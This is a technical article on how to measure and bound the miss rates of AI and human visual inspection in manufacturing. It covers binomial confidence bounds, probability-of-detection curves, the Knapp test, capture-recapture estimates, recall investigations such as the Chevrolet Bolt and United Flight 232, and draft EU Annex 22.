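The columns for one and two misses use the exact binomial bound. If the inspection misses k of n defects, the upper limit on its miss rate is the value of m at which k or fewer misses would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) mⁱ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i defects out of n. One miss among 149 defects is an observed miss rate of 0.7%, but the upper limit is 3.1%, so the trial no longer demonstrates a miss rate of 2% or less. The Bosch station caught all 104 defective needles in its test, so by the same bound its miss rate on such needles is at most 2.8%, with 95% confidence.

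A trial that allows no misses often fails a good inspection. If the true miss rate is 1% and the factory wants to show that it is below 2%, the inspection has a 22% chance of catching all 149 defects in the trial. With 313 defects and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 39%. It would need a true miss rate of about 0.1% to pass the 149-defect trial 86% of the time.

The factory has to choose the number of defects and the permitted misses before the trial starts. Suppose it tests 149 defects, sees one miss, and then tests 87 more to try to meet the 236-defect requirement, which permits one miss. An inspection with a true miss rate of 2% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.5%. Retraining a model on the defect it missed and repeating the trial with the same parts is worse, because the trial is no longer blind.

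Each severity class needs its own sample size. If 290 of 299 defects are minor and nine are critical, a perfect score is very little evidence that the system detects critical defects reliably, because the upper limit on their miss rate is still 28%.

### Repeated photographs of one defect

The formulas assume independent defects, so photographing 30 defective parts ten times each does not meet the requirement of 299. A model that misses a faint scratch in one photograph will probably miss it in the next.

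In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) ran 16 vials through an automated machine 30 times each. Three of the 50 ml vials contained large glass particles, small glass particles and stopper fragments, and the machine found the contamination in all 90 runs. That result would put the miss rate at no more than 3.3% if the runs were counted as 90 separate defects, but it allows a miss rate of up to 63% if they are counted as three. The machine missed the same three kinds of particle in all 90 runs with 10 ml vials.

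Three trained operators detected every particle by eye. Their perfect score is weak evidence too, because the test vials came from the same collection the operators had trained on.

If an experimenter photographs each of d defects k times, the photographs give about as much information on the average miss rate as this many separate defects:

effective number = dk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two photographs of the same defect. With 30 defects, ten photographs each and a correlation of 0.9, the 300 photographs provide about as much information as single photographs of 33 different defects. Repeats are still useful for measuring consistency. In Jambon and colleagues' trial, the machine missed the fibres in one 50 ml vial in 43% of runs and those in another in 70%, so the result of a single run on either vial would have depended largely on chance.

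### POD curves

A crack in a bridge or an aircraft engine is dangerous mainly when it is long, so engineers who inspect such structures want to know how detection depends on size. A probability of detection (POD) curve shows this. The experimenters record whether the inspection found or missed each flaw of known size a, and fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ ln(a)

Here p is the probability of detecting a flaw of size a. The fitted values of β₀ and β₁ are those that make the observed hits and misses most likely. Some studies use the flaw size itself instead of its logarithm.

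In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to a neural network's results on 239 photographs of real cracks. With crack length in millimetres, the parameters were β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858. They compared the curve with two published curves for human inspectors, one from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues and one from a DNV GL engineering guideline. The detection rates below come from the formulas for these three curves.

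| Crack length | Network | Inspectors, Campbell | Inspectors, DNV GL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | over 99% | 88% |

The network's curve reaches 90% detection at a flaw size of about 117 mm, which engineers call a90. Because a90 is an estimate, they also calculate a90/95, the size at which the curve's lower 95% confidence limit reaches 90%. a90/95 is always larger than a90, but testing more flaws narrows the gap. Finding 29 out of 29 flaws of a single size demonstrates 90% detection at that size with 95% confidence, but a fitted curve uses flaws of all sizes. Fitting one to hit-or-miss data usually takes at least about 60 flaws.

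The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table. Inspectors had already found and marked every crack in the 239 photographs, so cracks that people overlook were not in the test, and the marks may have helped the network. Campbell's experiment included no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so its figure for 300 mm is an extrapolation.

A POD curve also means little without the false-call rate, because an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would have a perfect curve. Bismut and Straub show that lowering the decision threshold raises the curve. Kompanets and colleagues set their threshold very low, at a confidence of 0.01, and their network marked non-existent cracks in 20% of the photographs. Its POD curve does not show these false calls, because a logistic fit to the logarithm of size always gives 0% at size zero. Campbell's formula, which uses the length itself,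 gives 38% at zero length, which could reflect false calls or just a poor fit at small sizes.

The 90/95 standard has no deep justification. Bismut and Straub trace it to aircraft inspection in the 1970s, where engineers chose it as a practical and reasonably cautious target. A car maker whose line produces thousands of parts a day may need to detect well over 90% of critical cracks.

Kompanets and colleagues added image resolution to defect size as a second variable in their formula and found that detection improved with more pixels per millimetre. A factory camera's POD curve therefore applies only at the resolution used in the trial.

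### How the choice of sizes changes the average

An average detection rate holds only for the mix of defects in the test, and a POD curve shows how much the mix affects the rate. Suppose two teams test the bridge network on cracks of 10, 50 and 300 mm. The first team uses 60% short cracks, 30% medium and 10% long. The second uses 10% short, 30% medium and 60% long.

| Test | Calculation | Average detection rate |
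|---|---|---|
| Mostly short cracks | 0.6 × 52% + 0.3 × 81% + 0.1 × 95% | 65% |
| Mostly long cracks | 0.1 × 52% + 0.3 × 81% + 0.6 × 95% | 87% |

The same network misses 35% of defects in one test and 13% in the other. If a factory knows the distribution of defect sizes in production, it can weight the probability-of-detection (POD) curve by that distribution to estimate the production miss rate.

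Trials designed to fit a POD curve need this correction most. Experimenters concentrate the flaws near the limit of detection, because flaws that everyone finds or everyone misses add little to the fit. The unweighted average miss rate from such a trial will usually be much higher than the miss rate on a typical mix of defects.

### Networks against inspectors on weld cracks

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, published what they believed was the first direct comparison between a trained network and human inspectors in ultrasonic testing. They scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld containing three cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, which the company Trueflaw had made by repeated heating and cooling. They then used Trueflaw's software to extract the crack signals from the data, weaken them to imitate smaller cracks, and insert them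 at new positions. This produced 20,000 images for training and validating the network.

The test had 200 new images, 86 of them with cracks, and three experienced inspectors judged the same set.

| | Crack depth for 90% detection | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 mm (smallest crack in the results) | 0 |

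The network found all 86 cracks, but fitting a curve requires some misses. Virkkunen and colleagues therefore added 30 invented misses of zero-size cracks to everyone's results, which slightly improved the inspectors' figures. False calls matter because someone who marks more than four per image, as Inspector 2 did, will hit some real cracks by luck.

The network outperformed the human inspectors on this test, and Virkkunen and colleagues called its performance superhuman. However, all 86 test cracks were versions of the three that the network had trained on. The inspectors had also practised on similar images, but a network can learn the details of three signals far more thoroughly from thousands of copies. Virkkunen and colleagues acknowledge that three cracks are too few to represent natural variation and that the network would probably not work on cracks in general.

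Later studies used more varied flaws. *Using Deep Learning to Automate the Detection of Flaws* (2021) tested a network on 18 complete ultrasonic scans from several nuclear reactors, covering 151,090 inspection points. The researchers did not balance the data, so almost every point was free of flaws, as in real use. Most of the false calls in the examples shown were shallow flaws just under the 0.1 mm reporting limit. The 2026 bridge study also used real cracks, but it compared its network with inspectors who had examined different cracks. Virkkunen and colleagues' trial made a better comparison because the people and the network judged the same images.

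### Simulated cracks for people who read X-rays

In November 2026, *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* simulated whole X-ray images using a physics-based model. The researchers placed 105 cracks of varying depth, width and position in a digital model of a weld, and five readers looked for them in images that each contained up to three.

The analysis assumes that each reading has a detection limit, the depth at which that reader would only just notice that crack. The limit averages 33.4 micrometres and varies for several reasons:

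| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Differences between cracks of equal depth | 14.9 micrometres |
| Differences between inspectors | 4.1 |
| Particular inspectors struggling with particular cracks | 0.8 |
| Repeated readings by one inspector | 2.1 |

Together these sources of variation give a standard deviation of about 15.6 micrometres, which puts 90% detection at a depth of roughly 53 micrometres. If repeated readings of one typical crack were the only source of variation, that depth would be about 36 micrometres. A trial that used one crack many times would therefore make the inspection look far more sensitive than it is. Thick parts of the weld, narrow openings and irregular surfaces all made cracks of the same depth harder to see.

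The researchers had to discard their first set of readings because they had let each inspector adjust the grey levels on the screen, which led to many more missed cracks. The final results come from fixed display settings and would not apply to a plant where each inspector adjusts the screen.

The paper also suggests that an average curve may be the wrong measure where safety is at stake. Engineers could instead report a low quantile, meaning the detection rate that all but the hardest combinations of crack and inspection conditions would exceed.

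### The Knapp test

Makers of injectable medicines have long had a formal method for comparing inspection machines with human inspectors. Knapp (1999), in *The Scientific Basis for Visible Particle Inspection*, traces it to 1980 at the drug company Schering-Plough, which wanted to validate a semi-automated machine. Knapp's starting point was that the same person may reject a vial one day and accept it the next. In a 1940 court case, an expert who had reported contaminated ampoules could not tell them from good ones on the witness stand. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, part of the US compendium of medicine standards, also describes visual inspection as "a probabilistic process".

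A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) sets out how a LEO Pharma factory in France ran the test:

1. Engineers assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle, such as glass, steel or fibre, in several sizes.
2. Five inspectors each judged the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per unit.
3. Units that people rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone". Those rejected 30% to 70% of the time were grey, and the rest were acceptable.
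4. The machine inspected the kit repeatedly. It passed if its average detection rate over the reject zone was at least as high as the inspectors' average.

An invented example with five units shows how the average can hide a weakness.

| Unit | Rejected by people | Zone | Rejected by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | Reject | 100% |
| B | 84% | Reject | 100% |
| C | 72% | Reject | 56% |
| D | 60% | Grey | 0% |
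| E | 10% | Accept | 0% |

Over units A to C, people average 84% and the machine averages 85.3%, so the machine passes. But it does worse than people on unit C and never rejects unit D, which people usually reject. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing detection rates by defect category, which would at least prevent a good result on glass from offsetting a poor one on fibres.

The machine can also be credited with a detection when it rejected the unit for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contains harmless air bubbles, and the engineers wanted to be sure that the machine was rejecting units because of the particles. After 50 runs, they had about 4,000 image sequences to check. To reduce the work, they used published tables that give the number of runs needed for 95% confidence. When people and the machine both detect 88%, the tables require 914 inspections of reject-zone units in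 total, or 12 runs with 80 such units or 31 runs with 30.

Using fewer units and more runs is reasonable if the trial only needs to show whether the machine matches people on this particular kit. It does not work for predicting performance on new particles, because repeated runs, like repeated photographs, do not add new defects. A factory that wants to make that prediction should add units, even though adding runs is cheaper.

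Posset and colleagues call for at least ten runs and an equal number of human inspections. They allow a factory to leave out the good units when it judges a machine against fixed detection rates instead of human inspectors, since a machine does not become tired or biased. A test without good units cannot measure false rejects, so the factory has to measure them separately.

Passing the Knapp test shows only that the machine is as good as the inspectors on the defects they usually catch. If the inspectors miss 15% of those defects, a machine that also misses 15% passes, even if reaching 10 ppm requires a much lower miss rate. A manufacturer with a numerical target also needs the binomial bound.

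### Real, manufactured and simulated defects

Real defects from production have the right shapes, textures and reflections, but collecting them takes time. In the earlier example with 100 critical defects per million parts, a factory would have to make about 3 million parts and find every critical defect among them to collect 299, or 30 million to collect 2,995. If the collection comes from parts that the current inspectors rejected, it leaves out the defects they miss, and any miss rate measured with it will probably be too low. Examining a random sample of accepted parts with a slower, more sensitive method can find some of those missed defects.

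Defects can be manufactured in any size, including sizes not yet seen in production. According to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, most studies cannot afford even a few hundred physical flaws, and a change of alloy can make the specimens obsolete. Defective vials are easier to make. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel* describes how hospitals can make kits in-house with any chosen defect at any frequency, but it reports no known published case of such kits being used to qualify an automated system. Manufactured flaws often have simpler shapes than real ones, so a model that finds every manufactured flaw could still miss real ones. For example, a machined notch has straight, open sides, while a real crack may be so tight that tilting it a few degrees makes it disappear from an X-ray.

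Simulated defects cost the least per image once someone has built and checked the simulator, but they can be unrealistic if it leaves out an important effect. In thick steel, for example, scattered X-rays can make up about half of the X-rays reaching the detector, and a simulator without scattering would make cracks look clearer than they are. When defects are edited into images, a network may also learn to recognise traces of the editing instead of the defect. Virkkunen and colleagues guarded against this by using the same software to copy crack-free sections of weld, so that good images also contained edited areas.

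A defect added to a stored photograph also bypasses the lamp, the lens and the fixture, so it can test only the model. Testing the whole station requires physical parts, which can reveal, for example, that the lighting fails to show scratches running in one direction.

Simulated and manufactured defects are therefore most useful for filling gaps between real defects, once testers have checked that they are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose a model catches 58 of 60 simulated scratches but only 21 of 30 real scratches of the same size. The simulated scratches are too easy to find, and adding another thousand would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong miss rate.

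## Production records and investigations of field failures

A trial with known defects measures a model's miss rate on parts chosen for the trial. On a production line, the model inspects far more parts, and the software can store every verdict. These records reveal false rejects much better than misses, because someone usually re-examines a rejected part and finds out whether the model was right, but people rarely inspect an accepted part again after it moves on to assembly or packing.

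### Misses that the records hide

Suppose two lines each make a million parts. Both models reject 1% of good parts, and reviewers judge every rejected part correctly.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts made | 8,163 | 10,000 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 20% |
| Rejected parts that prove defective | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Rejected parts that prove good | 9,918 | 9,900 |
| Defective parts shipped | 163 | 2,000 |

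Managers see only the defects that reviewers confirm among the rejected parts. Those figures are almost identical for the two lines, even though Line 2 ships 12 times as many defective parts. A fall in confirmed defects over time is just as ambiguous, because the process may have improved or the model may have started to miss more defects.

Pfab and Rothering could count both kinds of error in their solder-joint data because operators had already judged every joint. They built their models on the first half of the records, then ran them on the second half in five consecutive periods to simulate factory use. The table shows the two models that had met both targets in testing, which were to clear at most 1% of true defects and at least 40% of false calls. Both models are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

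| Period | Balanced forest: defects cleared | False calls cleared | Ordinary forest: defects cleared | False calls cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 67.5% | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 48.7% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 65.3% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 78.0% | 10.9% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 11.0% | 39.7% |

Both models exceeded the limit on missed defects from the first period, but they met the target for false calls in nine of the ten results. A factory using either model would have recorded that its operators had far fewer joints to check, but not the missed defects, because nobody would have looked at the joints that the model had cleared.

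Even this replay can't show how many defects an older inspection machine had missed, because the data include only joints that machine had flagged. The boards it passed went straight to the next process step.

Stored records also make it easy to choose a threshold in hindsight. Only two of the trained models met both targets on the test data with thresholds fixed beforehand, but nearly all would have met them if Pfab and Rothering had picked the best threshold for those data afterwards.

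### Customer returns

Returned products can reveal some missed defects, but they arrive late and never give a full count. A customer may throw away a cheap product, and a repair shop may replace a part without telling the manufacturer why it failed.

Field failure reports can also be too few to show a change in the miss rate. The hypothetical Model A's 200 escapes per million parts would cause about 3.4 field failures. If customers report half of them, the manufacturer can expect 1.7 reports. If the miss rate doubles, the manufacturer can expect 3.4 reports, but there is about a one-in-three chance that it will receive two or fewer. These reports would be mixed in with hundreds about parts that failed despite meeting the specification.

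Recall data do not give a miss rate for inspection. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) reports that visible particles accounted for 33% of US recall notices for sterile injectable drugs from 2017 to 2021. The same thesis cites a 2023 survey in which about half of 172 manufacturing sites still inspected by hand. The notices show that contaminated containers got past inspection, but not how many were caught, so they are not enough to determine whether people or machines miss more.

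### Estimating misses from two inspections

A factory can estimate how many defects it has missed if two inspections judge the same parts independently. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a model finds 90 real defects in a batch. An inspector who has not seen the model's verdicts finds 80, and 72 defects are on both lists. The model found 72 of the inspector's 80, or 90%. If the inspector's 80 are a fair sample of all the defects, the model found about 90% of all of them too. It found 90, so the batch should contain about 100:

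estimated total = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

| | Inspector finds | Inspector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Model misses | 8 | 2 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the number of defects that both the inspector and the model missed. If the two inspections are independent, the inspector misses the same share of defects whether or not the model found them. The number missed by both is therefore 18 × 8 / 72, or 2.

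The estimated miss rates are 10% for the model and 20% for the inspector. The model's estimate is based on eight misses among 80 defects, so the 95% binomial upper bound on its true miss rate is about 17%.

The method works only if the inspector examines accepted parts as well as rejected ones. If the inspector reviews only the model's rejects, every defect on the inspector's list is also on the model's. With 80 confirmed defects, the formula gives 90 × 80 / 80 = 90, and the model appears to have missed nothing. Someone also has to confirm that the parts on each list are defective, because false rejects would distort all three counts.

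#### Shared blind spots

The estimate is too low if the two inspections tend to miss the same defects. If the batch also contained 50 faint defects, and the model and the inspector each found ten of them, with two in common, the model's total would be 100, the inspector's 90 and the overlap 74. The formula would give 100 × 90 / 74, or about 122 defects, but the batch would contain 150.

| | Estimate | Truth |
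|---|---|---|
| Defects in the batch | 122 | 150 |
| Defects that both missed | 6 | 34 |
| Model's miss rate | 18% | 33% |

The model's and the inspector's errors were independent among the obvious defects and among the faint ones. The estimate fails because it treats all 150 defects as equally easy to find. Defects that the lighting hides completely from both the model and the inspector would not change the estimate, however many there were.

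The estimate can also be too high. If the model is good at finding fine scratches and the inspector at finding wrongly assembled parts, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. A manufacturer should not count on an overestimate, since faint defects are usually hard for both to find.

Software engineers have tested the method on defects in program code and design documents. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated six versions of it under 48 combinations of inspector ability, defect difficulty and share of difficult defects. They judged each version by whether it led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. A formula by Chapman did best:

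estimated total = (90 + 1)(80 + 1) / (72 + 1) − 1 ≈ 100

The correction matters when the counts are small. If the model finds five defects, the inspector finds four and only one defect is found by both, the simple formula gives an estimate of 20 defects in total and Chapman's gives 14. If no defect is found by both, the simple formula divides by zero.

Using real inspection data, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. A camera and a person may be less likely to miss the same defects than two people reading the same document, but this should be tested. It is safest to treat a two-inspection estimate as a lower limit on the model's miss rate. If the estimate is above the maximum allowed, the model probably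 fails the requirement, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that it passes.

#### Checking only the accepted parts

On many lines, parts the model rejects leave the line before an inspector sees them, so the model's and the inspector's lists of defects cannot overlap. *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling* describes a plan for this situation. Two or more inspectors examine a product in turn, each marking or correcting the defects they find before the next one starts. Their counts give an estimate of how many defects they all missed.

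The simplest estimate assumes that each inspection finds the same share of the remaining defects. If the model finds 90 defects and an inspector then finds eight among the accepted parts, each inspection misses an estimated 8/90, or 8.9%, and the estimated total is about 99 defects. If a blind trial has shown that the inspector catches 80% of defects, the factory can instead use that figure to estimate that the accepted parts contained 8 / 0.8 = 10 defects.

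Both calculations probably underestimate how many defects get past inspection. The remaining defects are the ones the model missed, and they may be harder than average for the inspector to find too. They are also rare. With an incoming defect rate of 1%, a batch of 10,000 parts would contain 100 defects, and only about one accepted part in a thousand would be defective. People miss more defects when defects are rare, so the inspector may catch less than the 80% caught in the trial.

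### Deployments with published numbers

Few studies report how AI inspection systems performed after deployment. *BoardVision* (2025) notes that most research on circuit-board inspection stops at measuring accuracy on curated datasets, and that few projects produce a system for operators to use. Vendors also publish accuracy figures, but without an independent check on accepted parts, these can omit defects the system missed, as a factory's own records can.

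A system in regular production may have been evaluated only on a test set. The Bosch station's perfect detection score, for example, comes from an evaluation set of about 380 needles, more than a quarter of them defective. Krishnaraj and Chopade caution that the station's performance depends on stable optical conditions and on adapting the system to new types of defect.

#### Solder inspection at a circuit-board maker

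Kogileru and colleagues, from Ulster University and the company Elite Electronic Systems, used production records to reduce false calls. For 917 component types, the inspection machine had flagged 544 real defects and made 54,019 false calls, so about 99% of its flags were false.

The machine flags a solder joint when a measured value falls below a tolerance, such as 45. For each component, the researchers collected the values that had caused false calls and lowered the tolerance to the 80th percentile of those values. When this would have let a known defect through, they set a different tolerance with a safety margin. In a simulation, false calls fell by 18% and all 544 known defects remained flagged.

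Both results follow largely from the method. Setting the tolerance at the 80th percentile keeps about 80% of the old false calls, and the safety rule prevents the release of any defect already in the data. A better test used 78 defects on five components, which the researchers had set aside when they calculated the new tolerances. The new tolerances still flagged all 78, but by the zero-miss rule they could release up to 3.8% of such defects.

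The paper reports this as a recall of 100%, but the calculation included only defects that inspectors found among the joints the machine had flagged. Nobody rechecked the joints that the machine accepted, so its miss rate remains unknown. The researchers did not remove any inspectors. They hope that every flag will eventually be a true defect, which would make manual review unnecessary, but a machine that raises no false alarms could still miss defects.

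#### A pilot on a kitchen-appliance line

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* describes a pilot on an active production line at Silverline, a maker of kitchen extractor hoods. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, and a screen shows the operator any suspected defects about half a second after each picture. The same station tests the electrical grounding and the motor. The defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false rejects of white hoods. If 10% of the hoods were defective, these results would be consistent with missing none of the defects or missing a third of them.

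Operators stayed at the station, where they could still notice defects that the model missed. But eye-tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less often during inspection. The paper presents this as a lighter visual workload, which it probably is. It also means that the operators had become a weaker check on hoods that the model accepted. A factory that keeps its inspectors beside a model should not assume that they still catch as many defects as they did alone.

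#### Cameras at GE Appliances

NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes AI cameras throughout a GE Appliances plant in Georgia. If a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to summon staff. Stopping the line probably limits how many ovens have the same fault, because workers can correct the cause before many more go through.

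The company's head of manufacturing estimates that each percentage point of improvement in a plant's performance saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year, but this performance measure is not a detection rate. The article gives no miss rate, and it does not mention anyone checking the products that the cameras accept or report that the cameras replaced inspectors. The executive does not expect AI to replace many people in the foreseeable future, and the company moves workers to other tasks when one area needs fewer.

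Stopping a line costs the company $300 to $500 a minute, so a false alarm that halts it for five minutes costs $1,500 to $2,500. A plant therefore has a strong reason to raise the decision threshold. The saving would appear in its records at once, while any additional missed defects might not appear for years.

### The Chevrolet Bolt recalls

Some missed defects are discovered only when a product fails badly enough for someone to investigate. General Motors (GM) recalled its electric Chevrolet Bolt because the batteries could catch fire when fully or almost fully charged. GM reported to the US road-safety regulator that the cause was two rare manufacturing defects in the same battery cell. GM's *Bolt EV and Bolt EUV* page for owners lists them as a torn anode tab, which is part of the cell's negative connection, and a folded separator, the thin layer that keeps the electrodes apart.

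GM and its supplier, LG, at first thought that the problem affected only some of the cars.

| Recall | Model years | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 20V-701 | 2017–2019 | 50,932 |
| 21V-560 | 2017–2019, including all cars in the first recall | 57,414 |
| 21V-650 | 2020–2022 | 52,417 |

GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-701* (2021) describes the condition as specific to cells from LG's plant in Ochang, South Korea. When GM announced the next recall on 23 July 2021, it again relied on LG's analysis to decide which cars to include. Three days later, GM learned of a fire in a Bolt outside the recalled group.

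Meanwhile, LG was taking cells apart, including used cells from customers' cars and new ones that had never been in a vehicle. According to GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-650* (2023), the results in August showed that both defects could occur in cells outside the recalled group. GM then extended the recall to every remaining Bolt. The last two recalls together cover 109,831 vehicles, the earliest of which were built in July 2016, five years before GM knew the full extent of the problem.

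In the teardowns, LG examined cells that had already passed its inspection, so it could find defects that ordinary production records cannot show. After the defects were found, GM still did not know what in the manufacturing process was causing them, according to the trade publication BEST.

GM's reports do not describe how LG inspected its cells or why the defective ones passed. LG had to take cells apart to find the defects, so a camera inspecting finished cells might have missed them however good its model was.

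GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-560* (2021) estimates that 1% of the recalled cars had the defect. Assuming for illustration that each battery had 300 cells and that dangerous cells occurred at random, 1% of batteries would contain one if only about 34 cells per million were dangerous. If the two defects that make a cell dangerous in combination were equally common and, again for illustration, independent, each would be present in about 0.6% of cells, or about 170 times as many as have both. An inspection plan that grades each defect separately could class both as minor and miss the danger when they occur in the same cell.

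### United Airlines Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart in flight. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces, and it crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), counts 111 deaths among the 296 people on board, plus a passenger who died of injuries 31 days later. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

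The failure began where excess nitrogen had made a small region of the titanium disk hard and brittle. The disk passed four inspections during manufacture. The titanium supplier tested the raw metal with ultrasound. General Electric, which made the engine, then tested the partly machined disk with more sensitive ultrasound, etched its surface with acid to reveal abnormal metal, and checked the finished disk with fluorescent dye.

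Ultrasound can detect cracks and holes, but the brittle region may not have had any at that stage. Acid etching reveals abnormal metal only at the surface, and the region may still have been deeper. Final machining probably opened a small cavity at the flaw. General Electric etched the disk before it reached its final shape, and the NTSB concluded that the flaw would have been apparent if the company had etched it afterward.

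A fatigue crack grew from the cavity while the disk was in service. Workshops removed the disk for inspection six times between 1972 and 1988, and inspectors accepted it each time. The inspectors used a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. By the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was almost half an inch (about 12 mm) long. Investigators found chemicals from the dye on the broken surface, which showed that the dye had entered the crack.

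The NTSB could not establish why the inspector missed the crack, but it identified several possibilities:

- The disk hung from a cable that covered part of the central hole where the crack was, and the inspector may not have turned the disk to expose that area.
- Loose powder, which the process uses to draw the dye out of cracks, may have fallen from the cable and hidden the crack.
- Inspectors often saw dye marks near the disk's rim but hardly ever in the central hole, so this one may have looked there only briefly.

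The third possibility resembles the low-prevalence effect. The NTSB also noted that such inspectors usually worked alone with little supervision. It found that United's inspection procedures paid inadequate attention to human limitations, and that this was part of the probable cause.

The six inspections were not independent chances to catch the crack, because all six used the same method and five took place in the same United workshop. A cause that hid the crack once could easily have hidden it again. The crack was too small to find at first, but General Electric's calculations suggest that it was long enough to detect at several inspections before the last. The abnormal metal may have made it harder to see. The NTSB recommended a second inspector for critical parts and more research into automated inspection.

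Poor records made it harder to find other dangerous disks. General Electric's files listed two disks with the same serial number, each linked to a different batch of titanium. Chemical tests could not establish whether the failed disk and its supposed sister disks came from the same batch. The NTSB warned that a recall based on serial numbers might therefore leave suspect disks in service. A factory that uses AI inspection faces the same risk if it cannot match a failed part to its image, its score and the version of the model that accepted it.

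### From a single failure to a failure rate

Neither official account identifies an AI inspector as a cause. People inspected the disk, and GM's reports attribute the battery fires to manufacturing defects without describing the inspection. The deployment studies at Elite, Silverline and Bosch do not document a field failure caused by an AI inspector either. Such failures may still have occurred, because a recall report can name a defect without identifying the kind of inspection that missed it.

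Investigations of field failures can show how much harm a missed defect can do. After Flight 232, a manufacturer of engine disks has good reason to class cracks as critical, however rare they are. Investigations can also show how an inspection fails, which helps engineers design better trials. For example, a trial of a disk inspection should include cracks in places the fixture partly covers.

Accident investigations cannot show how often an inspection misses cracks. One missed crack could reflect a miss rate of 1% if inspectors had examined 100 cracked disks, or 50% if they had examined two. General Electric had no earlier reports of cracking in this type of disk, so there was no useful count of the cracks that inspectors had caught. Investigators write accident reports about disks that failed, not about cracks that inspectors found in time, so a collection of these reports will contain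 misses and almost no successful detections.

Rechecking other accepted parts after a failure gives better evidence of how common a flaw is. After the crash, General Electric examined six disks that, according to its records, came from the same batch of titanium, and one had a similar brittle region. Inspectors then checked 37 disks still in service that probably contained titanium from the same raw materials, and all passed. Further examination confirmed anomalies in two of 213 other disks made by the same melting process.

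These counts describe particular groups of disks, and an anomaly is not necessarily a dangerous crack. They also do not give a miss rate, which would require the number of flawed disks that the original inspections rejected. Similarly, calculating a miss rate from GM's estimate that 1% of the recalled Bolts had the defect would require the number of cells with both defects that LG's inspection caught before they reached a car.

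## What regulators and industry standards require

Most inspection rules require the manufacturer to choose limits, justify them and prove that the system meets them, rather than setting a maximum miss rate. A few standards set numerical limits, but these are often far looser than a parts-per-million target.

In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition to their guides to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft, *Annex 22*, is unusually specific about how to test an AI model. It covers "critical" uses of AI in medicine manufacturing, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as deciding which vials of injectable medicine to ship.

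### Status of draft Annex 22

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025) and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but by June its *Final Minutes* (2026) gave early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described the text as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, and PIC/S had not announced its adoption by 12 November.

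The final version may treat some kinds of model differently from the draft, which bars critical uses of generative AI and of models that keep learning. Many comments supported allowing these uses. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in mid-2026 where experts discussed what safeguards such models would need, and whether they should still be barred from some critical decisions regardless of safeguards.

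Until the annex is final, the general rules on computerised systems apply. Regulators last revised those rules substantially in 2011, without machine learning in mind, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. The final annex would not be a US rule, but it could also influence practice outside Europe. PIC/S has 57 participating authorities, and according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, the drafting group includes two staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

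### What a factory must settle before testing

Under the draft, the factory first describes the model's task and all the common and rare variations in the images the model will receive. It divides these variations into subgroups where relevant, for example by type and severity of defect, by site or by equipment. A process expert then defines the acceptance criteria, which may differ between subgroups, and the factory approves them before the test begins. This stops engineers from choosing a threshold in hindsight, a practice that would have allowed nearly all of Pfab and Rothering's solder-joint models to pass.

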